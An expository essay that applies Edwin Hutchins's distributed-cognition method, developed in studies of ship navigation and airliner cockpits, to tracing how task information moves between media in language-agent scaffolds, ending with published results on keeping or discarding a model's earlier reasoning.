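# Tracing how information moves and changes form in AI agent scaffolds

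## Hutchins's question and the parts of a language agent

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, calculating and deciding in systems larger than one person, such as a ship's bridge or an airliner's cockpit. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed it by watching crews at work. He follows a piece of information, such as a landing speed, as it passes from a printed card to a spoken number to a marker on a dial. A language agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read files, run programs and act on the results. Task information in such an agent also passes through a series of forms, many of them outside the model, and Hutchins's method can be used to follow it.

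### The unit of analysis

Cognitive scientists have mostly taken the individual as their unit of analysis, asking how a person represents information and how the mind transforms, combines and passes on those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins asked the same questions about a whole cockpit, pilots and instruments together, and argued that they apply with little modification. He granted that thinking of organisations as cognitive systems was an old idea. He added a close study of the material in which people and instruments hold information, and of the physical steps that carry it from one material to the next.

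Hutchins had a practical reason for changing the unit of analysis from the person to the cockpit. A psychologist who studies one person has to infer inner states from behaviour in carefully designed situations. An observer in a cockpit can see the system's inner workings directly, because the weight display, the speed cards, the dials and the pilots' talk are all in the open. So Hutchins could explain a good deal of what the cockpit does without a theory of either pilot's mind. This outer description came first, and it limited what such a theory had to explain. He still counted the pilots' memories among the places where the speeds might reside, but admitted that without more evidence nobody could know how long those memories last or how good they are.

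*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) draws the boundary of such a system around whatever elements take part together in a process, wherever they are. On this view, a process can be cognitive even if it happens between several brains, and happening in a brain is not enough to make it cognitive. In a later paper, Hutchins gave a criterion for what to include, writing that the boundary should suit the phenomenon. For some phenomena the skull is the right boundary, for others a whole person is too large a unit, and for others a boundary at the skin cuts through interactions that the explanation needs.

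The choice of unit affects claims about AI. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit reasoning and verification steps around them, and then they played reasonably well. Someone who tested only the bare model would correctly report that it cannot coordinate, even though the larger system can. A reader who does not know which unit was tested will think that reports on the two contradict each other.

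### Inside a language agent

A language agent is built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Training sets the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that determine how the network responds to any sequence of tokens. Given a sequence, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until the output reaches an end marker or a length limit. A model call is this whole process, from input to finished output.

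The context window is the sequence of tokens that the model can take in on one call, including what it has written so far. Its length is limited. Van Duijn and colleagues liken it to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge. The weights may hold a lot about Python in general, but to repair a particular Python file, the agent needs the relevant lines of that file in the window.

A model call produces only tokens, so an agent needs tools to do things like open files. Tools are programs that the agent's developer has made available. The model's input describes the tools and the format for requesting them. A tool call is a part of the model's output, written in that format, that contains a tool's name and arguments. The tool result is whatever the program returns, such as the text of a file, a test report or, quite often, an error message. Ordinary software reads the tool call, runs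 the program and puts the result into the model's next input.

This software is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold assembles the model's input, interprets its output, runs the tools and stores the records.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately small agent, called Ark, to make these parts visible. Ark consists of 1,471 lines of Python, and the loop at its core takes up 18 of them. It has five tools: one lists files, one reads a file, one searches for text, one runs the project's tests, and the last ends the run with a patch, a text that specifies which lines to change. With gpt-5.4-mini, a commercial model, Ark solved eight of the ten programming tasks that Valente had assembled for it. Ten tasks of the builder's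 own choosing say little about how Ark compares with other agents, though they do show that so few parts are enough to get some real work done. Its loop runs like this:

1. The scaffold assembles an input from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the description of the task, and the record of earlier tool calls and their results.
2. It sends this input to the model, which writes a brief piece of reasoning and one tool request.
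3. The scaffold parses that text and checks that the request has a permitted action and usable arguments.
4. For an ordinary tool, the scaffold runs the program on the local machine.
5. It adds the request and the result to the record and goes back to step 1.
6. For a request to finish, it checks the proposed patch and either ends the run or sends the loop round again. It also stops the run after a fixed number of rounds.

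Commercial agents add a great deal to this cycle, but it is still recognisable. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for Codex, the company's programming agent. A single user message can set off many rounds of model calls and tool calls, and the turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. The scaffold and model are also separable. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex scaffold can work with models other than OpenAI's.

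### What carries over from one call to the next

The scaffold assembles the model's input on every call because the model is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from the call before. If the model received a file in round two and needs it in round nine, Valente explains, the scaffold must send the relevant text again. (The company that runs the model may save work by caching internal results for tokens already processed, but the model computed those results from the same tokens, so they add no information about the task.) In a long run, the record grows until it no longer fits the window or becomes very expensive to include, and the scaffold then needs a rule for what to leave out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls choosing what goes in "context engineering". A fact that the rule drops is unavailable to the next call unless a tool can fetch it again, and the model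 may be unable to tell from the remaining text that anything is missing.

The weights, by contrast, stay the same throughout the task. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that only further training changes them. When a test fails and the agent then tries something else, the failure has reached the model as text in its context window. Developers sometimes train a model on records of an agent's runs, and some scaffolds include such training, but the changed model is then used for the next task. If the agent behaves differently in round nine than in round two of the same task, the cause must be the input or the randomness with which most systems pick tokens.

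In early versions of Ark, for example, the model occasionally proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line to the system prompt requiring it to read every file first. By the end, the prompt had grown from 13 lines to 33, making it longer than the loop itself. These changes altered only text and left the model's weights untouched. The choice of model also mattered. Valente first ran Ark on two openly available Qwen models, which did poorly, especially at keeping to the required format and producing reliable patches. He got stable behaviour only after he switched to gpt-5.4-mini.

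In one respect, then, an agent is easier to observe than a cockpit. A pilot carries memories from one minute to the next that no observer can read, whereas a language model keeps none between calls. Task information passes between calls through the text that the scaffold assembles, or through files and running programs that a tool can consult again, and a developer can log nearly all of it. Ark includes a module that logs this information for each run. During a call, however, the observer faces the same difficulty as the psychologist. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity, but van Duijn and colleagues find few such studies of agents, as opposed to models on their own.

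For any agent at work, we can ask how task information gets from the user's request to the finished result, what forms it takes on the way, and what process makes each change of form. We can then ask what this path shows about where the computing happens. Suppose a user asks for the average of four hundred figures in a file. The model might produce the average directly, work through the sums in writing, or write a three-line program and copy its output. The final sentence of the agent's report could be identical in each case. A log of the run usually shows which of these happened. It is much harder to tell from the log whether the written sums contributed to the answer, and harder still to say whether the averaging in the last case belongs to the program, to the model that wrote it, or to the two together.

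### How far anyone has applied the method

Many recent AI papers cite Hutchins, usually to support a design or a general outlook. *Cognitive Workspace* (2025) draws on his ship study to argue that a model's external memory should be part of its architecture rather than a separate database it queries. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (2025) also borrows from him, but argues that distributed cognition describes systems well without giving a plan for building one. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) presents him as a forerunner of a theory of creative work between people and AI.

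Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, stay closer to the original. They treat interaction as information passing across minds, speech, bodies and devices, and they reanalyse several published systems in those terms. However, they study people who explore data with wall displays and headsets, and do not discuss language agents.

The fullest treatment of agents themselves is *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (April 2026). They draw mainly on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who used the term "cognitive artifact" for devices that hold or display information and so change the task a person faces. A shopping list, the standard example, replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them on paper, without improving the shopper's memory. Zhou and colleagues see the same thing in agents. With a memory store,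 the model can use a past fact that appears in its input instead of regenerating it from its weights. With a written procedure, it doesn't have to improvise the steps each time, and with a fixed format for tool calls, it doesn't have to guess how to phrase a request. Citing earlier surveys and frameworks, they contend that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model rather than to it. This is a plausible reading of recent engineering, but Valente's trouble with the Qwen models is a reason not to take it too far.

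Early in their review, Zhou and colleagues say they take an engineering lesson from distributed and extended cognition, that the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, but they decline the tradition's "stronger ontological claims". Later they cite Hutchins and describe an agent's operative intelligence as distributed across weights, memory stores, tools and runtime constraints, which sounds much like one of those claims. Neither passage is based on a traced task. They give the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change, but they use it to list what each component supplies. They do not follow a file name or a test result from one component to the next, and without that it is hard to judge whether "distributed" is a finding about such systems or a way of talking about them.

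Other frameworks also sort agents by their parts. Zhou and colleagues single out CoALA as the closest to their own. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) summarizes CoALA as dividing an agent into modular memories, a space of possible actions and a decision loop. A researcher can use such an inventory to decide where to look for task information, but not to determine what happened to any particular piece of it.

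Two searches of arXiv, the preprint server, found no study that follows one task through a language agent and records each change in the information's form, as Hutchins did for the cockpit. This is weak evidence that none exists, since such a study could be in a journal or on a company's website, or might not mention distributed cognition. The raw material for such a study exists. Zhou and colleagues report that production systems already log every model call, tool call and memory access, and that their operators use the logs for debugging and audits.

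## Representational state, medium and propagation in the ship and the cockpit

Anyone tracing how information travelled through an agent's run has to decide which logged events carried task information, what form it took in each, and whether two different forms held the same information. Hutchins had to make the same decisions when he studied ships and airliners.

### One bearing in five media

Near land, a ship's crew tracks the ship's position by taking bearings. A bearing is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north, so a lighthouse due east has a bearing of 090. If the lighthouse has a bearing of 120, the ship must be somewhere on the line through the lighthouse at that angle. A bearing on another landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the lines cross.

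Hutchins, in *Navigating US Navy Ships*, writes that he is a navigator himself and went to sea on a series of ships to study this work. The philosopher Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, gives a simplified version of the routine, with about five people and two landmarks. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book *Cognition in the Wild*, describe a team of up to ten who sight three landmarks and usually repeat the whole cycle every three minutes. A bearing of 120 degrees takes these forms on its way to the chart:

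| Medium | State that carries the bearing | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting device (a telescopic sight called an alidade) | Hairline at 120 on the degree scale | A bearing taker turns the sight until the landmark is in line |
| Telephone circuit | The spoken words "one two zero" | The bearing taker reads the scale aloud |
| Bearing log | The written figure 120 | A recorder on the bridge writes down what he hears |
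| Plotting arm (a protractor with a movable arm, called a hoey) | Arm at 120 on the protractor scale | The plotter, who keeps the chart, moves the arm |
| Chart | A pencil line through the landmark | The plotter lays the tool on the chart, lines it up with north and the landmark, and draws along the arm |

A representation is a physical or digital structure that somebody or something uses to stand for something else. The medium is what the representation is made in, such as sound, ink or the angle of a plastic arm. A representational state is the configuration of a medium at a given moment that carries information the task needs. The arm set at 120 is a representational state, but the same arm left in a drawer is not, because its angle carries no information about this fix. Re-encoding means producing a new state from an existing one, either in another medium or in a new form in the same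 medium. Propagation is the passage of task information through a series of re-encodings.

Blomberg quotes Hutchins describing the instruments as a bridge between the ship's situation in the world and its plotted position, on which "each state is a transformation of the previous one". Each transformation is trivial for the person who performs it, and together, in the right order, the transformations compute the ship's position. Hutchins calls this computation because he defines the word broadly, as the creation, transformation and propagation of representational states. That definition covers a team with a chart as well as a brain, and it leaves open whether such a team also thinks.

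The medium affects how long a bearing remains available. Anyone who isn't listening when the bearing taker speaks misses the spoken bearing, but can still read it in the log an hour later. In Bazerman's summary, the recorder also repeats each figure aloud for the plotter, so the bearing goes from speech to writing and back to speech before it reaches the plotting arm.

Two people can also use the same state differently. *Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, points out that a bearing may be just three digits on a scale to the bearing taker. The plotter has to recover the direction those digits stand for. A bearing taker who doesn't think of the digits as a direction can report an implausible figure without noticing. Seifert and Hutchins observed surprisingly high rates of error in such teams, though the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. A third bearing helps reveal errors,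 because two crossing lines give a position even if one is wrong, while three lines form a triangle that grows if one of them is off. Seifert and Hutchins also suggested showing bearing takers the full 360-degree circle instead of the partial scale they had, to remind them that the number is a direction.

Part of the definition concerns use. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, Hutchins (2010) argues that people make a material pattern into a representation by perceiving it in ways they have learned. Three pencil lines are a position fix only for someone who sees the sheet of paper as a stretch of water. A trace that records only marks and sounds leaves out what they represented, so it should also record who or what used each state and how they interpreted it.

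The analyst partly chooses where the trace begins. The table starts at the sighting device and treats the landmark as part of the world. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who contributed to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, objects to this in Hutchins's account. He argues that the landmarks on Point Loma, at the entrance to San Diego harbour, are there because of the map, and that the engineers and cartographers who put them there belong to the same body that made the map. The sighting device is a sensible place to start when asking how this crew got this line onto this chart, but explaining why the chart matches the coast would mean starting much earlier.

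### A distance read as a speed

In the position fix, one quantity, a direction, moves from medium to medium. Navigators also use their tools to obtain quantities that nobody has measured, such as the ship's speed in Hutchins's example. Suppose the crew has plotted two positions three minutes apart. The navigator sets one point of a pair of dividers, a hinged tool with two sharp points, on each position. He moves the dividers to a scale of yards without changing the gap and puts one point on zero. The other point lands on 1,500 yards. He drops the last two zeros to get the ship's speed, 15 knots (nautical miles per hour).

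This works because a nautical mile happens to be about 2,000 yards. That makes 100 yards a twentieth of a nautical mile, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers *n* hundred yards in three minutes therefore covers *n* twentieths of a nautical mile in a twentieth of an hour, which is a speed of *n* knots. The rounding makes little difference. With the more exact figure of 2,025 yards to the nautical mile, the ship is making about 14.8 knots.

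In Hutchins's analysis, the distance is first a span on the chart, then a span between the points of the dividers, then a span on the scale, and finally a number. The navigator never divides distance by time, and the time does not appear in any of these states. It entered the calculation earlier, when the crew settled on an interval of three minutes. If they had waited four minutes, the same reading would be wrong, since 1,500 yards in four minutes is only about 11 knots. Almost all navigators can use the rule and few know why it works, so the person who gets the answer need not know the arithmetic behind it.

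The final reading also depends on how the navigator uses the instruments. With the dividers on the scale, the navigator can read the gap between the points as 1,500 yards or as 15 knots. The instruments don't change between the two readings, so a photograph of them wouldn't show which quantity the gap represented.

### Three descriptions of the cockpit's speeds

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and doesn't produce enough lift at low speed. Before landing, the crew therefore extends slats and flaps, movable panels along the front and rear edges that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, set safely above the speed at which the wing stalls. Flying slower than that is dangerous, but extending the panels much earlier, at higher speed, puts heavy air loads on them. The crew has to make each change close to the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

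Hutchins describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 manage this. One flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. He admits that his account is somewhat stylised. He drew it from an airline's operations manual and his own experience, including more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer. It therefore traces the path the speeds normally take, which a particular crew may not have followed in every detail. He describes the activity three times, first as procedure, then as a set of representations outside the pilots, and finally as a set of processes inside them.

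A pilot might describe the procedure this way. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet, and props it up where both pilots can see it. Both pilots then set sliding markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials. For the 122,000-pound card, the markers go at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The first three are the minimum speeds with nothing extended, with the slats out, and with the slats out and the flaps at 15 degrees. The fourth is the speed for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. As the aircraft slows, the flying pilot calls for each new setting and the other pilot moves the flap handle.

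**Representations outside the pilots.** Here Hutchins asks where the speeds are at each stage and how they get from one place to the next. In his illustration, the weight display shows 121,600 pounds. The cards usually go up in steps of 2,000 pounds, so the pilot opens the booklet at 122,000. That completes the computation of the speeds, because each card lists a weight and the speeds for it, so choosing the weight also chooses the speeds. The booklet stays open, so either pilot can later check which weight they chose and compare it with the display a few inches above.

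The speeds move from the card into speech when one pilot reads them out, and onto the two dials when both pilots set their markers. The flying pilot may also read the numbers back so the other pilot can hear whether they are right. The printed card lasts for the working life of the aircraft, the marker settings for one approach, and the spoken numbers only as long as it takes to say them.

The crew uses the markers ten or fifteen minutes after setting them. When the airspeed needle gets near the marker at 227, the flying pilot can call "Flaps 0". The other pilot moves the handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. At this point the relation between needle and marker carries the information, and neither is enough alone. Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew creates a representational state, saves it, and uses it to organise what they do later.

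**Processes inside the pilots.** Hutchins asks only at this point what the pilots themselves have to remember and work out. Without markers, a pilot would have to recall the speed for the next change, read the current speed from the scale, and compare the two numbers. With markers, he doesn't need the numbers and only has to see whether the needle is near a marker. He still has to know which flap setting goes with which marker, because the dial doesn't show this.

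This is why Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid. They change the functional system, a term he takes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria for the internal and external structures that together carry out a task. Like the shopping list, the markers leave their user's memory as it was, but the system with markers gets the same result with less recall and more looking.

On the final approach the dial also has an orange marker at the target speed, and the pilot who is not flying must speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots off. In this part of the scale the base of the marker is about ten knots wide, so instead of subtracting one speed from the other, he can check whether the needle points at any part of it. The procedure doesn't mention this use, and the designers didn't intend it. An engineer told Hutchins that, for a similar instrument on the Boeing 757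 and 767, the specification does not give the width of the base. The designers drew it to fit between two large tick marks so that it would be easy to find and would never hide more than one of them. Hutchins found the use by looking at the dial as a set of representations, but he does not report how many pilots rely on it.

The order of the descriptions matters because the external description shows what is in front of a pilot before each step and what he has produced after it, and an account of his thinking has to explain how he gets from one to the other. Without it, a reader of the procedure might assume that the crew memorises a set of speeds and does mental arithmetic on them. For example, to set a marker at 177, the pilot must hold that number in mind while he finds its place on the scale, where many of the tick marks have no figures beside them. But he can look up the weights in the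 booklet, so a theory of how he does the task doesn't need to include a mental table of weights and speeds.

The external description narrows down how a pilot might be thinking but doesn't determine it. A pilot might read and set one speed at a time, or read several and rehearse them under his breath before setting them. The markers end up in the same places either way. On the final approach, a pilot could call "five knots fast" after subtracting one speed from another or after glancing at the orange marker.

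### A radio frequency in four forms

*Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (Hutchins and Klausen, 1996) describes what crews normally do, based on the recorded talk of one crew. It follows a radio frequency that appears in four forms: "one thirty two point eight", "thirty two eight", "one three two eight", and 132.80 as digits on the radio. Pilots use this frequency, in megahertz, to talk to air traffic control, and a wrong digit would put them on another channel.

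Hutchins and Klausen list the paths the frequency could have taken before they look for evidence of the path it did take. The landing speeds show why this is useful. Hutchins notes that the flying pilot can get the numbers for his own markers from the other pilot's voice, the card, or the other pilot's dial, and all three lead to a marker at 152. An analyst who has the voice on tape and sees the marker move will be tempted to connect the two, even if the pilot was reading the card. Listing the possible paths helps the analyst identify evidence that would distinguish them, such as a glance at the card or a readback that starts before the other pilot has finished. Without such evidence, an honest analyst leaves that step of the trace open.

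A difference in wording can give the analyst a reason to go back and check what a pilot could have heard. Suppose a pilot has heard only "thirty two eight" and then says "one three two eight". He must have got the "one" from somewhere else, perhaps from what he knows about frequencies. If he also heard the controller say "one thirty two point eight", he may have been repeating that in a different style.

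Hutchins and Klausen add that the analyst's transcript is itself a re-encoding. Whoever made it turned sound into writing and decided what to keep. A tidy transcriber might well write "132.8" every time the frequency comes up, since that is what everybody meant, and so erase the difference between the three spoken forms from the data. A transcript can also lose pauses, tone of voice, and where a pilot was looking as he spoke. Conclusions about form can only be as detailed as the record, so the analyst should know who or what made the record and by what rules.

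### What makes the forms the same

One objection to this account is that if the form changes at every step, it is unclear what has moved. "Thirty two eight" is about a second of sound and 132.80 is a row of digits, and they share no physical property that matters here.

Latour raised much the same difficulty in Keller and Bazerman's symposium. He admired the book, and took Hutchins's "propagation" to mean modification and translation rather than transport without change. He then asked Hutchins to be more precise about what passes from one medium to the next, and complained that the book relied on vague metaphors such as "glue" and "tissue" to describe how the parts are connected. All four forms are about 132.8 megahertz, but saying so doesn't answer his objection, which was about what makes that true.

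One possible answer is that two states have the same content if a mapping between their media preserves the relations that matter for the task. A mapping assigns to each possible state in one medium a state in the other. It preserves a relation if any two states stand in that relation exactly when their counterparts stand in the corresponding one. Hutchins describes the airspeed dial in almost these terms, as representing speeds by positions and numerical relations by spatial ones. If *p*(*v*) is the position on the dial for a speed *v*, then *v* is greater than *w* exactly when *p*(*v*) is further clockwise than *p*(*w*). A pilot can therefore see that the airspeed is below 152 knots when the needle is anticlockwise of the marker for that speed. A mapping for radio frequencies only has to give different frequencies different names. It doesn't have to preserve order or distance, because no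 pilot needs to know which of two channels is higher.

Any two collections of the same size can be matched by some one-to-one rule, though, however absurd, so the rule has to be one that the people involved actually follow. Hutchins's later point about learned ways of seeing supplies that condition. A more serious problem is that a mapping doesn't depend on how the match came about. Suppose today's crew forgets to set the markers, and the previous crew happened to land at the same weight. The markers are at the right speeds and the mapping from card to dial is perfect, even though nothing has passed from today's card to today's dial.

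The other answer is covariation with the source. A later state carries the information in an earlier one if it would have differed in a corresponding way had the earlier one been different. If today's card had listed 130 knots, a marker that the crew set from it would be at 130. The forgotten marker would still be at 128, so this criterion rules it out. The match can be rough. Weights a few hundred pounds apart often share the same card, so the markers follow the weight only in steps.

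Covariation is not enough either, as one of Hutchins's own recordings shows. Hutchins was on the bridge of a large ship, on its way into a narrow channel, when the main gyrocompass failed. The crew had to work out each true bearing from the magnetic compass, by adding up four terms:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Variation is the difference between magnetic and true north in the area, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's heading. Deviation is a small error caused by the ship's own magnetism. The crew left deviation out and plotted thirty-eight lines of position before the plotter realised what was missing. The lines formed triangles that were far too large. When the plotter added three degrees to each of three bearings, he got the small triangle he wanted. Information about the landmarks' directions had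 been reaching the chart throughout, since a different measurement would have given a different line, but the rule for turning measurements into lines was wrong.

A trace therefore needs both criteria. The mapping specifies what a state stands for, and covariation shows whether that content came from the previous step. An analyst can often work out the mapping from manuals, training and the layout of the instruments, but a recording of a single flight isn't enough to establish covariation, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the source had been different.

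The missing "one" in "thirty two eight" is a good test of both. Civil aircraft talk to controllers on frequencies between 118 and 137 megahertz, all of which start with a 1. Within that band, the mapping still works because dropping the 1 never gives two frequencies the same name. It fails over a wider range. Military aircraft also use frequencies from 225 to 400 megahertz, and the same rule would shorten both 132.8 and 232.8 to "thirty two eight". Whether the short form has the same content as the long one therefore depends on which frequencies were possible, and a listener can't tell that from the words alone.

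The dropped digit carried no information by the test of covariation, because the 1 is the same for every frequency in the band and so can't help anyone tell one channel from another. The short form keeps every digit that can vary. If the controller had said "one twenty seven point three", the short form would have been "twenty seven three".

The 1 still appears in the final display, and it can't have come from the phrase "thirty two eight". A pilot may have supplied it from training, or the equipment's design could have supplied it if the radio tunes only the civil band. Someone who had never learned the convention might take the same phrase for 32.8 or even 328. For this step, the analyst has to count the convention as part of the functional system, along with the voice and the radio.

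## The media inside an agent scaffold

A cockpit's media are easy to tell apart because a printed card, a voice and a marker on a dial are physically different. Everything in a language agent is numbers in a computer, so the useful differences are practical. An analyst needs to know how long a state in each medium lasts, who or what can read it, how exact it is and what limits its size. It also helps to know whether anything can compute on the state in place, without first copying it into another medium. A running program can sort a list in its own memory, but a model has to write the sorted list after the original in its context window.

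| Medium | How long a state lasts | Who or what can read it | How exact it is | What limits its size | Computing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The model, on every call; researchers with the files see the numbers but seldom the facts behind them | Good for common facts, unreliable for rare ones | The number of weights, fixed before the task | The network computes with them but doesn't change them |
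| Activations and key-value cache | Activations for a moment; the cache for as long as the operator keeps it | The same model; researchers with access to the machine | Exact apart from rounding, but hard to interpret | Chip memory; the cache grows with each token | Yes, during a call |
| Text in the context window | As long as the scaffold keeps sending it | The model, the scaffold, anyone with the log | Exact to the character | The length of the window | No, the model can only add text after it |
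| Written reasoning | One call, one turn or the whole run, depending on provider and scaffold | The model; often nobody outside the provider | Exact as text, though the content may be wrong or out of date | The window and the limit on output | No |
| Structured tool calls | As long as the record of the run | The model, the scaffold, the tool | Exact, and one wrong character can make the call fail | The limit on output and the tool's format | No, the scaffold first parses them into variables |
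| Tool outputs | As long as the scaffold keeps sending them | The model, the scaffold, anyone with the log | A copy of what the program returned, unless the scaffold cuts it | The tool's and scaffold's limits on length | No |
| Program variables | While the program runs | Code in that program; the model only if the program prints them | Exact within the number format | The machine's memory | Yes |
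| Files and version history | Until someone deletes them | Any person or program with permission; the model through a tool | Exact | Disk space | Programs can edit files; old versions stay fixed |
| Search index | Until a program rebuilds it | The search program; the model sees only the results | Exact for words, approximate for meaning | Disk and memory | Yes, the search program compares entries with a query |
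| Screenshots | The image shows one moment, and lasts as long as the scaffold keeps it | People, and models that accept images | Exact in pixels, though a model may misread small details | Resolution, and the tokens each image takes up | Not by the model; image software can crop or enlarge them |

### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

The weights hold what the model brings to every task. MiniMax reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its M2 model has 229.9 billion weights and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. The weights stay fixed during a run, so they can't record anything that happens in it.

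Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token, layer by layer, to predict the next one. In an ordinary text model, each layer also computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes in their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. The software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

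The cache may look like a separate memory of the task, but in an ordinary text model it adds no independent record. The keys and values at position *i* depend only on the weights and on the tokens up to that position:

(keys, values) at position *i* = *f*(weights, token 1, …, token *i*)

Anyone with the weights and the tokens can delete the cache and rebuild it. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because each sampled token becomes part of the sequence. A cache rebuilt on a different chip may differ slightly because of rounding. The weights and tokens also determine the activations during training, and MiniMax relies on this to avoid repeated computation. Many of the agent runs in its training data begin with the same text, so its software processes that text once instead of once per run. MiniMax reports that this makes training up to forty times faster.

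The formula also shows that when a scaffold deletes a passage from the middle of the context, the keys and values of every later token no longer fit the new input, because they depended on that passage. The server normally recomputes them, which leaves no trace of the passage in the cache but costs money. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, at 50 cents per million new input tokens and 5 cents per million cached ones. The paper compares VISTA, its own system for managing an agent's context, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code took in about two and a half times as many tokens per task as VISTA but cost only 13 percent more, because 93 percent of its input came from the cache.

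Some experimental systems pass a cache directly from one model to another, and a text log alone isn't enough to trace the information in them. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can merge with its own. The second model then works partly from numbers that its own text didn't produce. An analyst could still rebuild those numbers from the first model's text, both models' weights and the converting network, but would have to know that the transfer took place. Moving a cache between machines doesn't raise this problem when they run the same model on the same tokens, as the machines sharing MiniMax's pool of caches do.

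### Text in the window and states outside it

A tool call has to be exact, because the scaffold parses it into variables for the tool, such as a file path and a line number. A misspelt path produces an error or, worse, opens a different file, while a spelling mistake in the model's reasoning usually does no harm. The tool's output may leave out some of the data the program had. Xu and colleagues point out that if a mail server returns only the first page of a long inbox, even a perfect copy of the result contains only that page.

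Written reasoning is ordinary text to the model, but people often can't read it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares how four providers return it. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning, and Anthropic shows a readable summary but encrypts the full text. Google's Gemini models attach encrypted "thought signatures", and DeepSeek returns the reasoning in plain text. OpenAI says it doesn't want to show users the raw text because it doesn't train its models' reasoning to comply with its policies. A developer's complete log of a run can therefore include blocks that the model can use on its next call but that nobody outside the provider can read.

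When the scaffold drops text that no other medium holds, the effect depends on what the text was. Suppose a test report shows that a program fails on empty files, and the model concludes in its reasoning that the fault is in the function that reads them. If the scaffold removes the reasoning, the model can reach the same conclusion again from the report, using some extra tokens. If the scaffold removes the report, the agent has to rerun the test, and the result may differ if the agent has since changed the program.

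A program can hold four hundred figures in a variable and average them outside the model's context window. The figures enter the window only if the program prints them, so developers use variables to keep bulky results out of it. The variable disappears when the program ends, so a scaffold that starts a new program for every tool call loses its variables between calls unless the program saves them to a file first.

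A search index copies information from a collection of documents and arranges it for fast lookup. A keyword index lists the documents that contain each word. A vector index stores a list of numbers for each passage, computed so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. This lets a search find a passage that shares no words with the query. With either kind, if someone edits a file and the index isn't updated, a search will still match the file's old contents.

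A screenshot shows what was visible on a screen at one moment and omits anything behind a window or further down the page. The same situation can reach a model as an image or as text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The scaffold sends each frame to the model as a grid of characters, nearly all of them one token each. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has also finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone. The grid gives the model each cell's contents directly, without the first step an image requires of working out what is where.

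### Keeping or discarding written reasoning

Scaffolds differ in whether they send a model's earlier reasoning back to it on later calls. Several groups have tested the effect of this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without its earlier reasoning, keeping the tool calls and their results in both cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports a test on Tau-Bench Retail, in which an agent handles requests from simulated shop customers. GPT-5 did better through OpenAI's Responses API, which can pass earlier reasoning back to the model, than through an older interface that can't. MiniMax (2025) ran M2 with and without its earlier reasoning on five tests covering customer service, web research, general assistance and software repair.

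Li and colleagues tested eight openly available models built by others. They used up to 794 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which an agent uses tools to work through two to eight user requests. They deleted all reasoning from earlier requests but kept the reasoning for the current one. They ran every condition three times and scored the results with the leaderboard's checker. The table gives success rates in percent.

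| Who ran the test | Model | Test | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Tau-Bench Retail | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Tau²-Bench | 64 | 87 |
| MiniMax | M2 | BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| MiniMax | M2 | GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| MiniMax | M2 | xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| MiniMax | M2 | SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Baichuan-M2-32B | BFCL | 0.5 | 51.8 |
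| Li and colleagues | GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 2.7 | 19.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-Z1-32B | BFCL | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Ling-mini-2.0 | BFCL | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 34.9 | 34.4 |
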